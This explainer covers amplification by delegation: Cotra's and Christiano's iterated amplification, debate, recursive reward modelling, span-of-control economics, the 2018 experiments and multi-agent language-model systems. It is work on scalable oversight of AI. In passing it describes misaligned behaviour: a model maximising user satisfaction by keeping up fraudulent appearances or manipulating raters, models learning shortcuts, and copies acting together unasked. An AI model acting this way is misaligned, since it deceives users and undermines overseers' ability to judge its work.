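# Amplification by delegation: how a person directing many AI assistants can do more than a person alone

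## What is amplification by delegation?

Amplification by delegation is a proposal from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. A human takes on a task too large or too hard for one person, hands parts of it to copies of an AI model, and combines the results. The human and the copies together are slower and cost more than the model on its own. If the proposal works, they are also more capable, and developers can use the combined system to oversee or train the next model.

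The standard example is a personal assistant. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Ajeya Cotra imagines a person who looks after a client's affairs and has a model that does the job roughly as that person would. The person asks one copy of the model to schedule the client's recurring team meetings, another to choose the client's lunch order and another to balance the client's budget. The person could do all of this alone with more time, but the copies run much faster than a human and many can run at once, which frees the person to work on combining their answers. Cotra expects the resulting decisions to be much better than those of an unaided human. The gain comes from the copies' speed and number and from how the person combines their work, since the model has learned no new skill.

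### The parts and the loop

The overseer, H, is the person who sets the task, hands out the parts and decides what to do with the answers. The assistant, A, is the model. Amplify(H, A) is the system made up of the overseer, many calls to the assistant, and other aids such as an external memory. Amplification means building that system. The overseer usually does this by decomposition, dividing a question into subquestions whose answers help answer the original one.

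Amplify(H, A) is expensive, because every decision takes up a human and many calls to the model. Distillation deals with the expense. Developers train a new, faster model to reproduce what the combined system does, and that model becomes the assistant in the next round. In Cotra's notation the whole scheme fits in three lines:

```
A ← an untrained model
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

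On the first pass the assistant's answers are worthless, so the overseer, H, ignores them and the model learns from H's own work. On the next pass H has a slightly useful assistant and gives slightly better answers, and the next model learns from those. H is the same human on every pass, and only the assistant improves. This has confused readers of Cotra's post, because she writes that the combined system takes over H's role in training the next model. One reader proposed pseudocode in which something else replaces the human.

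Cotra's example also starts with an assistant of nearly human ability, which, as she acknowledges, assumes far more powerful imitation learning than existed when she wrote. The loop can start with a much weaker assistant. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) begins with one that answers at random. It first learns the easy questions that the overseer can answer without help. The overseer can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, and the assistant learns those in turn. At each point the overseer and assistant together are modestly better than the assistant alone, which keeps learning to match them.

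### The trade-off behind the proposal

Suppose developers want a model that is a good personal assistant, and that the model could far outdo any human if they could define "good" exactly. They can't, so they have to choose a training method that works without an exact definition. Cotra arranges the options along a spectrum.

At the broad end, developers let the model find its own way of working and reward it according to how satisfied they are with the eventual results, or they have it infer people's deep, long-term values from their behaviour and act on those. Such a model may discover strategies that no human would have thought of. It will also pursue whatever the training objective captures, which will be a stand-in for what people care about. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and a fair guide to whether a system benefits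 society. A model that maximises it hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Cotra argues that even a stand-in that is almost right could have a disastrous optimum.

At the narrow end, the model copies a human expert or receives a reward at each step based on how reasonable its choice looks to a human. This keeps it within the range of known human behaviour. Cotra thinks this reduces the risk of misalignment considerably but does not eliminate it, and that it severely limits the model's ability. She asks how to build a system that is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its overseer wants, and also much more capable than the best humans, if people can align only models that imitate humans.

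Amplification by delegation still trains the model by imitation but changes what it imitates. The model learns to copy a human with helpers, then a human with better helpers, so the limit on its ability rises while each training step stays narrow. This doesn't settle whether the system is still aligned after many passes, and Cotra makes the scheme conditional on amplification and distillation both preserving alignment.

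Christiano and colleagues reach the same idea by asking where a training signal, meaning a measure of how well the model is doing, can come from. A program can compute one for Go, and a human can supply one for image labelling by doing the task or judging the result. But there is no good source for comparing two designs for a city's transit system, because human judgement may be far from the best possible and waiting to see how the systems turn out takes ten years for each data point. They call such tasks "beyond human scale". Amplification is meant to supply a signal for these tasks by combining smaller judgements that a human can make.

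### The AlphaGo Zero analogy

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017, had already shown that a loop like this can work. Its neural network quickly estimates which moves are promising and who will win. Before each move, the program uses those estimates to guide 1,600 steps of tree search through possible continuations, and it then chooses a better move than the network's first estimate. Training adjusts the network to predict the result of the search directly. Better estimates improve the search, which gives the network a better target, and the cycle repeats until the search no longer changes the network's estimate for any move.

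In the terms above, the search is the amplification and the training is the distillation. In his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy. The loop needs an operation that improves a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). If people can find one that also preserves alignment, the same algorithm should produce systems that are powerful and aligned.

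The analogy captures the structure of the loop better than what guides it. Charlie Steiner, commenting under the post, observed that a game of Go ends with a winner, which keeps the learned guesses from drifting away from reality altogether, and that even two players making random moves produce a result to learn from. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

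Delegated work has no final score, and Christiano and colleagues write that its objective is only "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". In the transit example, copies of the assistant might estimate the costs of each design, find out which groups of passengers it would serve badly, and look for risks. Someone then has to decide how much disruption during construction is worth how much convenience afterwards. The system's only definition of a good plan is how the overseer weighs these things, and the model is supposed to learn this along with the skill. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, says that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, whereas amplification builds one from scratch. So if the overseer divides a question or weighs the answers badly, no result like a lost game will reveal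 the mistake.

Success at Go is also weak evidence about alignment. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* (2018), Alex Mennen points out that people tend to measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating alignment from capability. A program that wins more games is doing more of what its makers want, but a personal assistant could become more effective without becoming more faithful to the client. Christiano acknowledges in his own post that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped for a different kind of improvement, in which a policy that is already close to aligned gets more time to think.

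### From capability amplification to amplified oversight

The idea is older than the Go program. Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification*, first posted in October 2016, starts from the difficulty of saying what a powerful AI system should do. Imitating humans or taking actions that look good to them is not enough, because people want such systems to exceed their own abilities and judgement. Simple goals such as keeping a bridge from falling down leave out most of what matters, and stating human goals in full would be a massive project. So he proposed leaving "good" undefined and instead defining a way to turn a policy into a better one. He had earlier called this "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", but dropped both names as too broad.

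In Christiano's example, an assistant cannot say whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble, but a human can work out the answer by asking it other questions. The human asks how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano allowed the process to be very inefficient, perhaps taking a day to improve on a policy that runs in one second. He noted that amplifying indefinitely would approach something very like HCH, his idealised human who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. He was not confident that this made the alignment problem easier, and acknowledged that it might only restate the problem.

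By 2018 the transformation had become a training method called Iterated Amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested it on five toy problems, using a hard-coded program in place of the human. Two related approaches appeared the same year.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI agents argue against each other before a human judge. Irving and colleagues came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better. The main difference is that a debater defends an answer, while amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy with no stake in the overall answer.

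*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which earlier agents help the user evaluate the work of the next agent, which then learns by reinforcement from those evaluations. To train a model to write a novel, for instance, the user would have helpers summarise the plot and check the prose. Leike and colleagues count this as an instance of iterated amplification, with a learned reward in place of the original's imitation or supervised learning.

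Researchers now usually treat all three as forms of scalable oversight or amplified oversight. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues define amplified oversight in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) as the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise AI systems even when those systems surpass human experts. Shi, Christ and colleagues list iterated amplification among the mechanisms of amplified oversight in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026).

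The emphasis has shifted along with the name, from producing answers to judging them. In the 2018 experiments, the combined system produces an answer and the next model learns to reproduce it. In the experiments of Jain and of Shi and their colleagues, people with AI help mostly judge another model's answers or behaviour. Training on judgements was part of the idea early on. Christiano's 2016 post proposed training each new agent with a reward function, and the 2018 paper suggested that in many important applications developers would probably use the combined system to define a reward, then train the model to maximise it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

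### Better than whom?

The claim that delegation "amplifies" somebody is ambiguous until one says what the combined system has to beat. Let q be the quality of the work on some task. Three comparisons recur in the literature:

- Better than the unaided human: q(Amplify(H, A)) > q(H).
- Better than the AI alone: q(Amplify(H, A)) > q(A).
- Better than both: q(Amplify(H, A)) exceeds whichever of q(H) and q(A) is higher. The usual name for this is complementarity.

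Cotra's personal assistant example compares the combined system with the human alone. The training loop requires the combined system to do better than the AI assistant alone, because otherwise a new model has nothing to learn from it. Christiano and colleagues say that ten agents working together need only do "10% better" than one to provide a useful signal.

Whether it is harder to beat the human alone (H) or the assistant alone (A) depends on how good the assistant is. When A answers at random, beating A is trivial and improving on H is harder. Once A is better than H at the task, the human can beat H just by repeating A's answers, but can beat A only by adding something. For example, Shi and colleagues report that on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, unaided committees of human raters were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%. A combined system that scored 64% would beat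 the committees but do worse than the model alone.

Both baselines also need a specified amount of time and number of copies. A human who does worse than Amplify(H, A) over an afternoon might match it given a month, since the copies in Cotra's example only do what the human could have done more slowly. Christiano and colleagues compare the combined system with a single copy of the assistant, which suits their purpose because they are training a single copy. But a single copy is too lenient a baseline for measuring what the human contributes, which should be done by comparing the combined system with an equal number of copies working together without the human.

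## How can a person with assistants do more than the person alone?

Christiano's *Capability amplification* gives an example that is close to the smallest case of delegation that works. The assistant couldn't say whether salt or sugar is more soluble, but the person worked it out from the assistant's answers to three simpler questions.

The assistant knew the relevant facts but had no way of getting from the question to the ones that settle it. The person supplied that by choosing what to ask and doing one division, and didn't need to know how much of either substance dissolves in water. Christiano gives the person twenty seconds and counts whatever answer they have by then as the combined system's answer. Given an afternoon, the person could have looked up the figures, and the assistant would have saved time without improving the answer.

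### Where the gain comes from

The most obvious advantage of having assistants is that they can work in parallel, which saves time but doesn't improve the quality of the work. If a person has ten unrelated errands that each take an hour, ten assistants finish in one hour what would take the person ten.

Assistants also add to the thinking that goes into a single question. Christiano allows a day to improve on a one-second assistant. In that time, even one copy could answer tens of thousands of questions in sequence, and each question can depend on earlier answers. For example, the person knew to ask about a litre of water only after learning how people measure solubility. But extra time doesn't always help. Christiano asks how workers who have never learned calculus, and who each work for only one day, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them can understand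 the theory in a day, so the group would have to write correctly about something that no member understands. He thinks this is a hard problem, and it is an open question how many tasks can be divided well enough to avoid it.

Some tasks involve more material than one person can read. A hundred assistants could each read a hundred pages and write a one-page summary, which leaves the person with a hundred pages to read instead of ten thousand. Christiano counts the ability to handle longer inputs as one way a system can be "better". But the person sees only what the assistants included, and an assistant may omit a detail on page 40 that matters only because of another on page 7,000, which a different assistant read. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a similar risk with AI agents that take many steps and return a concise result, because the summary can hide the point at which the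 decisive action occurred.

An assistant may also have skills that the person lacks. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, model problems that have two kinds of difficulty, where the AI knows more about one and the human more about the other. A contract dispute, for example, might depend on both a foreign tax code and what the client will accept. If the human can build on the AI's partial work, the pair can solve problems that neither could solve alone. Otherwise, the human solves only the problems she could have solved without the AI. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who finds that current AI tools are bad at making partial progress on problems they can't fully solve. In Cotra's personal assistant example, the assistants have learned to do what the person does, so none of the gain comes from skills the person lacks.

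Asking for several attempts helps when good work is easier to recognise than to produce. Suppose an assistant writes a correct proof three times in ten, and the person can always tell a correct proof from a faulty one. If the attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Someone who can't tell correct proofs from faulty ones has to pick one at random, which gives only a 30% chance of a correct proof.

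One assistant can also check another's work. If one answer in five is wrong and the checker catches three quarters of the wrong ones, only one answer in twenty is a mistake that gets through. This too depends on the assistants' errors being independent. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. A vote among copies of the same assistant has the same weakness.

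### How many assistants can one person direct?

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra supports the idea of amplification by remarking that chief executives with large teams can produce "orders of magnitude more" in a day than they could without help. The economist Garicano (2000) studies this kind of delegation in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. He shows that a hierarchy is a natural way to organize work when it is costly to match problems with the people who know how to solve them. Production workers learn to handle the common or easy problems, and specialists deal with the exceptional or harder ones. Alfred Sloan, once head of General Motors, said in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions".

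Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, extend this theory to AI agents, which can take the workers' place. Each worker attempts one task at a time and solves a share z of them. The rest go to the manager, who spends a fraction h of a task-time on each, whether or not she turns out to know the answer. With n workers, n(1 − z) unsolved tasks reach her in each task-time and take up hn(1 − z) of it. Her time runs out when this equals 1, so the number of workers she can direct, her span, is

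n = 1 / (h(1 − z)).

If the assistants solve 80% of tasks and each remaining task takes her a tenth of a task-time, her span is 1/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50.

The assistants would have done most of the fifty tasks correctly without the manager, even though the arrangement looks like Cotra's chief executive. Suppose she can solve 95% of all problems, including every one that the assistants can solve. In the time one task takes, she would solve 0.95 problems alone, the fifty assistants would solve 40 without her, and together they solve 47.5. She therefore adds 7.5, about eight times what she could do by herself. If the assistants improve until they solve 90%, her span doubles to 100 assistants, but she adds only 5. This is because she still deals with ten referred problems, and more of them are too hard for her.

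The span is also a number of tasks, which can differ from the number of copies. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than humans. Five copies working at ten times her speed would get through the fifty tasks. Even faster copies wouldn't raise the number of tasks, because her own time limits it.

Much of this gain depends on a low h. *The Turing Valley*, by Ide and Talamàs, sets h to 1, so that a referred problem takes as long as a fresh one. The span at z = 0.8 is then only 5, and the manager handles one problem per task-time, as she would alone. Delegation changes which problems she works on, which can raise or lower her success rate. Suppose that out of 100 problems she can solve 60 and the assistants can solve 60, with 40 in common. The assistants pass on the 40 they can't solve, and she solves 20 of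 them, so her success rate falls from 60% to 50%. If the assistants then learn to solve ten of the problems that neither she nor they could solve before, they pass on only 30. She still solves 20, and her success rate rises to 67%.

### The cost of checking

The manager in these models hears only about failures, which works as long as assistants know when they have failed. An AI model can return a wrong answer with no sign of trouble, and to catch those she has to look at every answer. Ide and Talamàs don't include this cost, but it is easy to add. If checking one answer takes a fraction r of a task-time, the span becomes

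n = 1 / (r + h(1 − z)).

If r is 0.05, she can check twenty answers in the time it takes to do one task, and the span drops from 50 to about 14. The table keeps h at 0.1 and varies the quality of the assistants.

| Share of tasks the assistants solve | Span without checking | Span with checking (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 50 | 14.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 19.6 |
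| 100% | no limit | 20.0 |

However accurate the assistants become, she can't direct more than 1/r, or 20, of them. Halving the time it takes to check an answer would raise that limit to 40. If checking an answer takes as long as doing the task, she might as well do it herself.

The gain from delegation depends heavily on the kind of work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to perform but hard to verify. Catalini and colleagues base an economic theory on this difference. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so people's capacity to verify limits how much useful output they get from AI agents. They think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since a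 person can check them in seconds. Their argument is theoretical, and showing how tight the limit is requires measurements of actual review work.

A manager can raise her span by checking less. If she checks one answer in five at random, the average effort per answer falls to 0.01 and her span rises to 33, but she misses any errors in the four out of five answers she doesn't check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating attention on changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, on highly uncertain cases, and on actions that affect people other than the delegator. This is better than checking at random if she can tell in advance which cases those are. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also points out that supervising each step less moves the work of verification elsewhere. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agents may do without asking, then validate the result and repair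 any damage afterwards.

Companies get around the limit by adding layers. Fourteen managers can direct fourteen assistants each, or 196 in total, while the executive at the top looks only at what the managers send up and relies on them to have checked everything else. If the managers are also copies of the model, the problem of shared blind spots returns, because AI is checking the work of AI.

### Work that the person cannot hand over

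Some of the person's time goes on things that nobody else can do for them. They have to decide what they want, and in a case like the transit plan they have to decide how much disruption is worth how much convenience. Call the share of each task that has to stay with the person d. Each task now takes d of their time, plus the cost of managing the rest:

d + (1 − d)(r + h(1 − z)).

If d is a tenth and the other numbers stay as before, this comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.07, or 0.163 of a task-time. The person can do about six tasks in the time one would take alone, compared with fourteen under the earlier formula. Even if the assistants were infallible and their work needed no checking, the person could do at most 1/d, or ten, tasks in that time. Computer scientists call this bound Amdahl's law. Adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel.

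A small d is therefore very valuable. Letting the assistants decide what matters would reduce d, but it would also hand them some of the judgement that was supposed to guide the work.

### What human hierarchies achieve

Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that hierarchy raises the output of US law offices by at least 30%. They used 1992 census data on 9,283 offices and compared actual revenue with what the offices would earn if partners and associates each handled a representative share of the clients' problems without working together. Average revenue per lawyer was $227,000, and they estimate it would have been at most $175,000 without collaboration. If working together took no time, it would have been about $280,000.

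Garicano and Hubbard used the number of associates partners chose to hire to estimate how much productive time is lost to coordination. A partner should keep hiring until the next associate costs as much as they bring in. If partners stop while the average lawyer in the office still brings in much more than an associate costs, each additional associate must contribute less than the average. From this gap, Garicano and Hubbard infer that a partner with n associates has about (n + 1)^0.71 people's worth of productive time. The first associate therefore adds 64% of a person's productive time, and two lawyers in a hierarchy lose at most 18% of the productive time they would have had working separately.

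The 30% can't be compared directly with Cotra's "orders of magnitude", because Garicano and Hubbard compare a team with the same people working separately, whereas Cotra compares the team with the executive alone. By her comparison, their formula implies that a team of about 26 could produce ten times one person's output, and a team of about 650 could produce a hundred times. This extrapolates the formula a long way, since the average partner in the data had 0.6 associates. Still, it suggests that she is right about chief executives mainly because large companies employ a lot of people.

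Other kinds of work might gain more than law does. *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2007), an earlier version of the study, calls the effect "substantial but not dramatic" and attributes this to the diversity of lawyers' problems and the customised solutions these need. The estimated exponent also varies within the profession. It is about 0.87 for an office of corporate lawyers and 0.50 for one that represents plaintiffs in negligence cases, where a first associate would add only about 41% of a person. These figures can't tell us the exponent for AI assistants, because it depends on how long it takes to explain a problem to them and understand their answers.

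### Doing more and doing better

Cotra's remark is about output per day, but she also concludes from it that a person with AI assistants may be able to do things they couldn't do alone. The economics of hierarchies supports the remark much better than the conclusion. In both the law-office model and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, a more knowledgeable person knows everything that a less knowledgeable person knows. A team can therefore solve exactly the problems that its most knowledgeable member can solve. The average quality of the work rises because clients who would have had an associate working alone now benefit from the partner's skill, but no client gets better work than the partner could have provided.

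A team needs one of the other sources of gain to do better than its best member. It might combine different skills, as in *The Turing Valley*, or build an answer out of many smaller ones, as with the salt and sugar. Speed can also improve quality when there is a deadline. If a person has until Friday to choose between two transit plans, and has time to examine the costs of only one, they will choose better after assistants have examined both. With another month, they might have reached the same decision without help.

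## How do copies of a learned model serve as assistants?

Copies of a learned model are fast and plentiful, and they avoid several of the problems of working with human staff. Law offices lose some of their lawyers' time to coordination, and a firm that hires staff has to find them, pay them and keep them busy. An overseer can call a copy just once to answer a single short question, which nobody would hire an employee to do.

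Copies can also work one after another, each starting when the previous one finishes. Christiano and colleagues point out that this lets copies handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel, which are an obstacle for human teams.

They add that each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives, so the overseer doesn't have to manage incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences. This describes their own design better than today's commercial models, which developers train for many purposes. Even copies trained this way can still share a mistake or act together without being asked.

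The biggest difference from a firm is that the copies' collaboration needs to achieve much less. A firm that paid ten people to do slightly more than one person's work would soon close, but Christiano and colleagues need the copies' work only to "help *at all*". The inefficiency is temporary, because after distillation a single call gives the improved answer. If quality had a simple scale and each round added 10%, eight rounds would more than double it. This assumes that every round brings a real improvement and distillation keeps it. Coordination losses like those in law offices would slow the process but not stop it.

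### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into a training procedure for answering questions, in which four processes run side by side:

1. The overseer, H, takes a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of the assistant, A, replies. H repeats this a fixed number of times and then gives a final answer, and the system records every move.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict H's moves, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what H answers at the end.
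3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of copies of A.
4. A trains on those questions and final answers, and learns to answer directly without asking subquestions.

The predictor, H′, is meant to save the time of the overseer, H. It has to learn only how to divide questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. But H has to keep giving demonstrations as A improves, because A's replies change and H′ has to learn how H would respond to the new ones.

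In each round, the combined system breaks a question down by only one level. The depth builds up over successive rounds because the copies' answers already reflect what A learned from earlier breakdowns. If all goes well, A eventually behaves roughly like an exponentially large team of copies of H, although no such team exists.

The trained model doesn't have to follow H's steps. Christiano and colleagues think this flexibility is important because solving a problem in independent pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The drawback is that H's subquestions no longer explain how the model reaches its answers.

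### An example with permutations

A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of items. Write σ for the rule, and σ¹³(1) for the place where item 1 ends up after thirteen applications of it. Suppose that σ moves eight items around this cycle:

1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 6 → 1

H can look up the effect of applying σ once, and the look-up is always correct. For larger powers, H halves the exponent:

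σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(1), H asks a copy for σ⁶(1) and gets 8. H then asks another copy for σ⁶(8), gets 5, and looks up σ(5), which is 3, so σ¹³(1) is 3. The second question depended on the answer to the first, so having both copies available at once would have saved no time.

The copies have to learn sixth powers before they can help with thirteenth powers. At the start of training they can't compute any powers, but H can square or cube the permutation using look-ups alone. For example, three look-ups give σ³(1) = 7. Once A has learned to cube, H can find σ⁶(1) by asking for σ³(1) and then σ³(7), and A learns sixth powers from the results. A learns exponents 2 and 3 first, then 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and finally 32–63.

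Someone who followed the same recipe for σ⁶³(1) without a trained assistant would have to make 63 look-ups, because each halving of the exponent doubles the number of questions. With a trained assistant, H only has to ask two questions and make one look-up.

Another of the test tasks, finding the shortest path through a network, shows that dividing a question can help even when a subquestion is no easier than the original. To find the first step from x towards y, H asks a copy the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps the one that the copies estimate is closer to y. Choosing between two candidates should be slightly more reliable than accepting one, so A can learn from the result.

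### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five tasks, with a hard-coded program in the role of H.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the program standing in for H |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | Given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z), what is the value of x? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of a permutation of 64 items? | 7,000 |
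| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers also trained models in the ordinary way, on tens of millions of questions with correct answers. Amplification reached similar accuracy with, at worst, a modest slowdown, even though the only correct answers to full questions that A saw were ones the combined system had worked out. OpenAI said the goal was to match ordinary training with less information, not to surpass it.

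Amplification saves the expert's time, but it needs about twice as much computation per question because the system has to produce its own training answers. Each answer requires between three and ten calls to both A and H′, which takes about as much computation as then training A on it.

The number of calls to H is roughly a thousand times smaller than the number of labelled examples, but each call supplies a decision about how to divide a question or combine replies, whereas a labelled example supplies an answer. Before training began, the programmers also knew how to divide every task. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, since predicting a human's decisions might take a high-quality language model. They still expect learning to divide a task to require fewer resources than learning to do it.

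These experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, or whether a model could learn the messy divisions people would come up with. A program could check the answer to every task, which made the experiments easy to evaluate, but tasks "beyond human scale" don't have answers that can be checked this way. Permutations also involve no value judgements, so success with them can't show that an assistant picks up its overseer's values along with the skill.

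A has to train on every kind of subquestion H might ask, as well as on the questions people care about. In the toy tasks, one set of questions covered both. In a real application, such as a transit plan, the designers would have to work out in advance what subquestions H might ask.

### Language models as directors

A language model can answer many kinds of question, so developers can now build the combined system without training an assistant from scratch. They usually let a model direct the work as well. This model, called the lead agent, divides the task among other models, called subagents, and combines what they return. The human makes the original request and reads the result.

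Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans a search for information and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent has its own context window (the amount of text a model can take in at one time) and returns only its main findings. The lead agent can then start more subagents if there are gaps.

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 directing the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. For example, the combined system identified the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed. Running agents and searches in parallel also reduced the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

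Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. Delegation therefore takes nearly four times the computation of a single agent. Anthropic says this extra computation is the main reason the system works. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

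Early lead agents also delegated badly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query. One told its subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage", and one of them looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers responded by telling the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. They also told it how many subagents suit each kind of query. So people shaped in advance how the system delegates.

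Anthropic considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for most coding, where fewer parts can be done in parallel, and for work in which all the agents need the same context.

### Delegation or extra computation?

If delegation helps mainly by using more tokens, a single agent with the same number of tokens might do as well. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving one agent and five multi-agent arrangements the same limit on reasoning tokens. The test questions each required a chain of several facts.

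With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.8% for the best of the five arrangements. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best arrangement 42.3%. But the arrangement most like the 2018 procedure, in which a planner divides the question into steps for successive workers, stayed at 38.7%.

Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. When one agent writes a message to another based on a text it has read, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the text did, and it may well contain less. An agent that makes perfect use of the full text therefore can't do worse than one that sees only messages about it.

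Real models don't make perfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, dividing the question into steps worked better than leaving it to one agent. Their experiments also exclude tools such as web search, which Anthropic's subagents use to bring in new information. The inequality also gives no advantage to an agent whose material doesn't fit into its context window.

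*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system for inputs of that size. The lead model starts with a short description of the input, including its length, and writes code to examine parts of the input rather than reading it directly. The code can also send parts to other models, so a few lines can hand out thousands of small tasks. In the main experiments, GPT-5 directs the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so these assistants are not exact copies of the director either.

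Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that could write code but couldn't call assistants, which lets us separate the benefit of delegation from that of the code. The table gives scores out of 100. In the last column, assistants can call further assistants, down to three levels.

| Test | GPT-5 alone | With code only | With code and assistants | With three levels of assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
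| Answering questions from 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Understanding a code repository (CodeQA) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Classifying and counting list entries (OOLONG) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Delegation adds little on the first test, where the documents don't fit into GPT-5's context window. Nearly all of the improvement comes from being able to search the documents with code. Delegation helps more on OOLONG, where the system has to judge the meaning of almost every entry in a long list. GPT-5 with code alone does worse than plain GPT-5 there, but adding assistants raises the score by 20 points. The average cost per question rises from $0.14 for GPT-5 alone to $0.43 with one level of assistants.

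More delegation doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-Coder, adding a second level of assistants lowered its OOLONG score from 48 to 26. They attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors, which the assistants also made once they were writing code.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found a similar pattern with two other open models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG alone, 60% with one level of assistants and 55% with two. On a simple search for a phrase hidden in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 100% correct alone to 70% with two levels of assistants, while the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek's rise on OOLONG from 0% alone to 42.1% with one level of assistants is misleading, because DeepSeek alone had found the answers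 but given them in the wrong format.

Showing each copy only its own subquestion may still help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model on problems made of nested parts. One model writes all its working in a single sequence. The other starts a fresh copy of itself for each part and receives only the answer. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), for instance, it gives double(2) to a fresh copy, which returns 4.

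On problems like those in training, the model with fresh copies learned from fewer examples, but the single-sequence model caught up with enough data. On problems only modestly longer, the single-sequence model failed badly, while the one with fresh copies stayed accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. In the training problems, an intermediate result might happen to equal the final answer, and a model that can see that result may learn to copy it instead of solving the problem. A fresh copy can't do this because it never sees the intermediate result. The 2018 procedure also gives each subquestion to an independent copy, although Christiano and colleagues did not test whether it has this benefit.

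### What the director contributes

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a director delegates. The director can't use tools or answer the question itself, and it sees only part of the material. It has to divide the task, choose subagents from a fixed pool of models and combine their results. Every director has the same pool, so differences in the final score reflect how well each one directs.

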